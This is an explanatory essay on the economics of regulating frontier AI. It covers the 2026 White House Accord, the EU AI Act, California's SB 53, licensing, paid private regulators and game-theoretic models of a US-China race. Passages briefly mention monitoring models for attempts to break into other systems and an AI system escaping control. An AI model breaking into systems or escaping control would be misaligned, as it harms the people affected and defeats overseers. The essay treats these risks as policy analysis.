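A rule on safety effort, such as a minimum testing period or level of security, addresses the externality by making developers take precautions that mostly benefit other people. The inspections that enforce it also reduce moral hazard. A disclosure rule addresses hidden quality by making developers reveal what they know. A speed rule, such as a cap on the computing power used for capability research, addresses the contest because nobody can win by going faster than the limit.

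A developer can obey any one of these rules and still cause the problems that the others address. It can spend a required month testing one model while it trains the next. It can publish alarming test results and still keep its customers if the danger is to other people. It can obey a limit on development speed while leaving its models easy to steal.

Speed is also the hardest to police. A regulator can check in minutes whether a company has published a report, but to enforce a speed limit it has to know what the company's chips are doing, and the company could label capability research as safety work. Companies would also have a reason to cheat. Gan points out that a secret advance improves a company's odds of winning even when all the others obey.

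### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

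The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
| --- | --- |
| **December 31, 2026** | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| **December 31, 2026** | Hired an external auditor |
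| **December 31, 2026** | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| **January 31, 2027** | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| **January 31, 2027** | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against a standard the company wrote itself. A company under pressure could then lower the standard instead of breaking it.

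The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether to make its steps law later. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks would require liability, regulation and a change in the race. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

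Public promises still have some force. Journalists and rivals will notice if a company has no auditor by the end of December, but they will find it much harder to tell if a company has an auditor and ignores the findings. The accord therefore puts the most pressure on companies to take the steps, such as hiring an auditor, that matter least by themselves.

### Why audits may leave the race in place

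Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, audits can lower the risk only by leading companies to do more or better safety work. The table compares some possible rules in Gan's main scenario, where each company normally spends 5% of its computing power on safety.

| Rule for every company | Share spent on capability research | Catastrophe risk |
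| --- | --- | --- |
| **No rule** | 50% | 75% |
| **Spend 10% on safety** | 59% | 68% |
| **Spend 25% on safety** | 75% | 54% |
| **Spend at most 10% on capability research** | 10% | 52% |
| **Spend 25% on safety and advance at the best common pace** | Set jointly | 4% |

If companies that spent 25% on safety kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations imply that the risk would fall to about 46%. In the model, they instead increase capability research, which shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 16. Capping capability research at 10% lowers the risk slightly more than the 25% safety rule, without any extra safety work, but lengthens the takeoff to 28 months.

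Gan's model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. Its companies use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. This does them no harm in the model, which leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff, but real companies need that revenue. On the other hand, the accord doesn't require any company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, so 54% may be an optimistic estimate of what it could achieve.

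Audits could also help companies watch and respond to each other, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a hazard of 5.5% a year allows pacing only if each firm sees the other's progress within six months. Quarterly audit reports on each company's progress could meet that limit, but annual ones would be too slow. The accord's auditors will check safety controls, so the companies would have to extend the audits to cover capability.

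Even a good audit works only if someone acts on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems, and clarity about who is responsible for what. The accord covers some of this inside each company but does not require companies to publish the results, so customers and insurers may learn nothing from them.

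### The binding rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must generally document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

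Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. In the testing game, the expected fine at that maximum would exceed the $26 million gain from skipping tests if the regulator caught just one offender in eleven. The duties apply only to models that reach the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

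California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

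SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety or require developers to hire an auditor. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, which would not stop a company from skipping $10 million of tests even if the state caught it every time. California can fine companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, but they can publish weaker ones, so the law gives them a reason to promise less. The disclosure is still useful, because investors, journalists and other governments can compare companies' frameworks and notice when a company weakens its own.

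Federal control in the United States rests mainly on executive action. An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework in which companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The framework protects the companies' intellectual property and uses a classified threshold, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who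 gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

The administration has not published the framework, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats every company alike, and companies cannot easily challenge an unpublished rule, though secrecy may be sensible for the details of a weapons test. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the June directive as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system.

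| Rule | Main method | Market failure it mainly addresses | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **White House Accord** | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Moral hazard | No limit |
| **EU AI Act** | Required testing, risk reduction and documents | Externality and hidden quality | No limit |
| **SB 53** | Published frameworks and incident reports | Hidden quality | No limit |
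| **US pre-release access** | Government tests, sometimes followed by restrictions | Externality, especially from misuse | Can delay a release but not development |

None of these rules directly addresses the race between AI developers. Time spent on tests may slow a company down a little, but the company still keeps the reward for being first.

### What a licence changes

Under an ordinary safety standard, a developer judges for itself whether it complies and may face a penalty later, whereas under a licence it needs permission first. The difference matters most when a mistake would be irreversible, and when developers disagree about the danger.

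Requiring developers to get a licence could reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five developers would go ahead with a harmful project. Suppose a regulator is as likely as a single developer to misjudge the project (16%), but its errors are independent of theirs. The project then goes ahead only if the regulator and at least one developer are both wrong, which has about a 9% chance of happening. However, the regulator would also block a project worth +1 to the world 16% of the time. A licence is therefore a good idea when a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

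A licensing regulator would also have a lot of influence over the race. A 30-day review for every company would leave their order unchanged. But if the regulator cleared one company in a week and its rival in three months, it would give the first a head start. Published criteria and fixed time limits would reduce that risk, but the current American framework has no published criteria.

### Regulators for hire

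Governments may struggle to write good rules for a technology that changes every few months. In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets as an alternative. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators, one of which every developer must hire. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for clients, but a regulator can lose its licence if its clients miss the targets. Tomei and colleagues see regulatory markets as one structure in which audits and other market mechanisms could operate.

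A private regulator could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and it could change its tests without waiting for a new law. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it would also make rules that its clients have to follow. But it would be hard to judge a regulator by its record of preventing rare disasters, because one whose clients have never caused a catastrophe may be excellent or just lucky.

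Competition between private regulators could also reproduce the problem the regulators are meant to solve. Developers would like to pass quickly and cheaply, much as Chilean drivers did. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used an evolutionary model to study how a government should pay such regulators. They warn against "bounty incentives", which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, because developers learn how strict each regulator is and behave well under the strict ones, which then catch nobody and earn no bounties.

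Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. In an invented example, every regulator charges a developer $5 million. A careful inspection costs the regulator $3 million and a superficial one costs $1 million, and developers behave unsafely only when the inspection is superficial. The government offers $10 million per developer, either as a bounty or as a vigilant incentive, and discovers half of the unsafe behaviour that regulators miss.

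| Regulator's profit per developer, in millions of dollars | Careful regulator | Superficial regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bounty incentive** | 2 | 4 |
| **Vigilant incentive** | 12 | 9 |

No bounty is ever paid, so the superficial regulator earns more because its inspections are cheaper. With the vigilant incentive, the superficial regulator loses $5 million on average and the careful regulator does better. The vigilant incentive works as long as the government discovers more than a fifth of what regulators miss.

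The table gives both regulators the same number of clients. If developers could choose their regulator and twice as many chose the superficial one, it would earn $18 million for every $12 million the careful one earned. Careful inspection would then be more profitable only if the government discovered more than 80% of the unsafe behaviour that regulators missed. That would be difficult, since governments would be hiring private regulators partly because they lack the skill to inspect frontier models themselves.

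Assigning regulators to developers would remove the competition for lenient reviews. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Industrial plants there had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became more truthful, and plants polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, but the companies could copy part of the reform cheaply, and without a new law, by paying the AI accord's auditors from a common fund.

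### Rules that miss the danger

A regulator can enforce only the safety work it can observe, so companies may concentrate on that work. A developer that has to pass ten specified tests might take staff off the search for unforeseen dangers and assign them to those tests, which would improve its scores while the neglected dangers grew.

Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. They are easy to check, but better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would need about 5.6 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below the EU threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold and can classify a model by its capabilities, so this weakness is mainly a reason to keep the rules up to date.

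Rules can also be too strict where the danger is low. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, compulsory safe development makes teams worse off when the risk of a setback is below a third. Unnecessary precautions also delay useful products and occupy staff who could work on greater dangers. Applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, as the EU tries to do, reduces this problem. Standards that are too weak can backfire as well, as Laufer and colleagues showed for a weak minimum on one firm in a supply chain.

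### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules or their enforcement to suit themselves. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

Large companies can profit from regulation by making it expensive for smaller rivals to comply. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for a start-up that earns $50 million. The start-up might never enter the market. Fewer competitors would mean less risk in Gan's model, but customers would have less choice, and the remaining companies would have more influence over their regulator.

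Exemptions can solve much of this problem. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and few small companies could afford to train a model above its computing threshold. Exempting small companies completely would be unwise, because a new company may be desperate for customers, as the new inspection stations in New York were. A government could instead pay for a small developer's audit, which would keep the safety requirement and remove most of the barrier.

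Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the White House Accord himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord places no burden on companies that stay out, so it is a poor tool for excluding competitors. If the drafting served the signatories' interests, it more likely did so by sparing them penalties and limits on how fast they develop AI. The usual criticism that safety rules protect leading companies from newcomers would therefore fit a costly licence much better than the accord.

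## Can one country act while others race?

A national law binds only the companies within a country's reach, so the government faces the same kind of choice as an unregulated developer. Suppose a country could slow its AI companies at a cost of $100 billion in lost business, preventing $300 billion of expected damage around the world. If a quarter of that damage would have fallen on its own people, the country would lose $25 billion overall (100 − 75), although the world would gain $200 billion. If foreign companies used the delay to take its customers, the country would lose more and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

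Governments still have better incentives than companies, since a large country would bear far more of the harm from a worldwide disaster than any one company would. They also have good reason to prevent local harms, such as fraud and data leaks, whatever other countries do. Acting alone is hardest when the danger crosses borders and the country that develops the technology first gains a large reward.

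### The choice between the United States and China

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries, such as the United States and China, as identical. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing what the other will choose. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

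Accelerating alone pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20%, so the left side is 18.

| Shared cost (*c*) | Both at baseline | One accelerates | Both accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **10** | 70 each | Accelerator 78, other 42 | 60 each |
| **25** | 70 each | Accelerator 63, other 27 | 45 each |

When the cost *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. When it is 25, each country accelerates only if it expects the other to. However high the cost, the countries can still both accelerate, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs *c* whatever it does.

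In a longer version, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose the cost is 10, each round is a year, and each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable only if a country earns about 0.9 more a year by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 8 more. Even the smaller figure may be hard to reach, since faster development often brings in more revenue. As with companies, countries that can respond to each other may hold back without this extra income, but only if they can detect acceleration. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification essential.

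### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Real-options theory deals with when to make an irreversible investment. Uncertainty normally favours waiting, because an investor who waits can learn more and avoid an expensive mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies the theory to two states that can each deploy AGI or wait, and finds that they may deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so.

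The first state to deploy pays *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V* to that state, and otherwise a disaster costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

first state: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second state: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it does not affect that choice. The state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

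Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state $200 billion. A state would deploy once AGI was worth $12.5 billion to it, although it would expect to lose money unless AGI was worth at least $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster were twice as costly, the upper limit would rise to $112.5 billion and the lower one would not change.

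A state's confidence in its own precautions makes this worse. If each state believed that its own system had an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, each would deploy even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it, just to stop the other from going first.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. If the rival had only an even chance of deploying, waiting would halve the expected damage. The state would then deploy only if AGI was worth more than $37.5 billion, and a costlier disaster would deter it. Tan's model therefore fits the last days of a race better than a decision years earlier about whether to start one.

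It also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. James Fearon disputes this kind of assumption in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. In the example, if the loser could count on 44% of AGI's value, neither state would deploy until the benefit justified the danger to both, but no court could force a victorious superpower to share.

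### When pausing is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state takes full precautions, which makes it less likely to win but removes the danger if it does.

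Each state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − *W*, and both lose *C* in a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage, which works like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Luck affects the result as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, equals 1/*m* in their formula. The table shows results for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

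| Outcome | States are level | Frontrunner leads by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both race** | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| **Both race or both pause, depending on trust** | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Frontrunner pauses, laggard races** | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Both pause** | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

If both states move at the same pace, a lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard has more to gain, so it takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to make it pause. When neither state leads, halving the winner's advantage lowers the two limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

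However, even if both states "pause" in this model, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence safely and wins the prize. If a moratorium instead left both states with nothing, and a state that broke it was certain to win, either state would gain by breaking it unless *C* was above about 5.7, compared with 1.6 for level states in the table. The paper's argument therefore supports a slower and safer route to superintelligence more strongly than an indefinite ban.

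Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control, citing experts' warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. The polls they cite are mostly American, but a stable pause requires both governments to be afraid.

The three models differ mainly on what a country achieves by holding back alone.

| Model | Players and choices | Effect of holding back alone | Result |
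| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | Two identical countries choose a baseline or accelerated pace | The danger stays the same | Both may race at any level of danger; restraint is also stable if the danger is high enough |
| **Tan** | Two states deploy AGI or wait | The danger stays the same | States may deploy at an expected loss, and a worse disaster doesn't deter them |
| **Roussel and colleagues** | A frontrunner and a laggard race or pause | The danger falls, because the careful state may still win | Both pause if they fear a catastrophe enough |

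The last assumption seems reasonable for a country with a clear lead, but a country that is level or behind cannot expect to reduce the danger much by itself.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also give its rival a reason to stop racing. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the laggard gives up the pursuit of transformative AI and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Each time the leader learns something new, it hands over something slightly older, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. The leader is sure to finish first, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's experiments might have caused.

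Sometimes the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the loss from losing the race is four times the gain from winning, and the states agree if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share.

Paying the laggard to stop would be simpler, but it often fails. While the laggard stands still, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. If the leader paid everything up front, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, so the bargain needs no outside enforcer.

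The leader wants to verify that the laggard isn't doing secret research, and the laggard wants to verify that the leader isn't hiding discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive if one side, whichever it is, can't check on the other at all. A laggard may not bother to cheat if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very harmful. A leader whose discoveries can't be observed can promise to share something on fixed dates, although a run of bad luck might leave it with nothing to share, which would look like cheating. They did not test what happens when neither side can check on the other. Checks on secret research would matter most when transformative AI seemed close, since a laggard would then have the best chance of winning by cheating.

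The model for this bargain is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is one reason, and another is that many countries rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Some research suggests that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, although joining the treaty makes it less likely to start a weapons programme.

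AI would be harder to inspect. In the collection that includes Fearon's paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Such standards might reduce the fear of a surprise attack but would do little about a civilian system that escaped control.

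The knowledge-sharing bargain also lets the leader keep working towards transformative AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China should stop dangerous advances everywhere while keeping today's safe uses. That would remove more of the danger, but both countries would have to give up pursuing transformative AI.

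The two governments have agreed to much less so far. In September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Talks could help them reach a shared view of the danger, which is necessary for cooperation according to the RAND report, but exchanging views does not let either side check what the other is building.

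### Is the race real?

A government may also be racing against a rival that isn't trying to win. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that this has happened before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Hitler had decided against a full programme by June 1942. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years and needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield thinks the American project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Similar mistakes led to the American missile build-up after 1957 and an earlier build-up of bombers. American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500, but in 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers.

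Learning the truth did not stop these programmes. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after hearing in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, but Belfield says no other scientist left.

Readers of the essay objected that Belfield had picked cases that suited his argument. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as when the United States expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he meant the cases as a warning and did not claim that governments overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. He also accepts that the scientists' original decision was defensible, given what a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have meant. The examples support checking what a rival is doing before starting a crash programme, but they don't show that China is not racing.

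Anyone can now test many of a rival country's AI products. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and was 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, it was around 3%, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Some claims about Chinese models are exaggerated. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but he disputes the company's claim that it rivals the best American ones, citing a joint American and British government assessment.

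These figures make it hard to argue that Chinese competition is an illusion. But they cover only released models, and a 3% gap in test scores is weak evidence of how many months separate the best unreleased ones. They also measure ability, not intent. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles than it did, but chose not to. Similarly, Chinese companies can compete hard for customers without their government racing to build superintelligence. Evidence that it is racing would have to come from elsewhere, such as government spending, the use of large data centres, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

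### What chip controls do to the gap

American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips. They probably make the American lead larger than it would otherwise be, since American developers rely heavily on computing power to stay ahead. But the lead narrowed in 2026 while the controls were in force. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes part of the difference between the two countries to American laboratories relying on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese ones get more out of fewer resources.

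A wider gap gives the United States more time to slow down without being overtaken. In Roussel and colleagues' example, it also lowers the level of fear at which both states are certain to pause, from 8.9 to 3.6. But if the harm from losing control is set at 2.5, two evenly matched states could agree to pause, while a state trailing by 0.2 would race. Stafford and Trager's model also suggests that a leader that feels secure has less reason to offer its rival anything. The controls could still help bring about a bargain if the United States offered to relax them in return for restraint it could verify.
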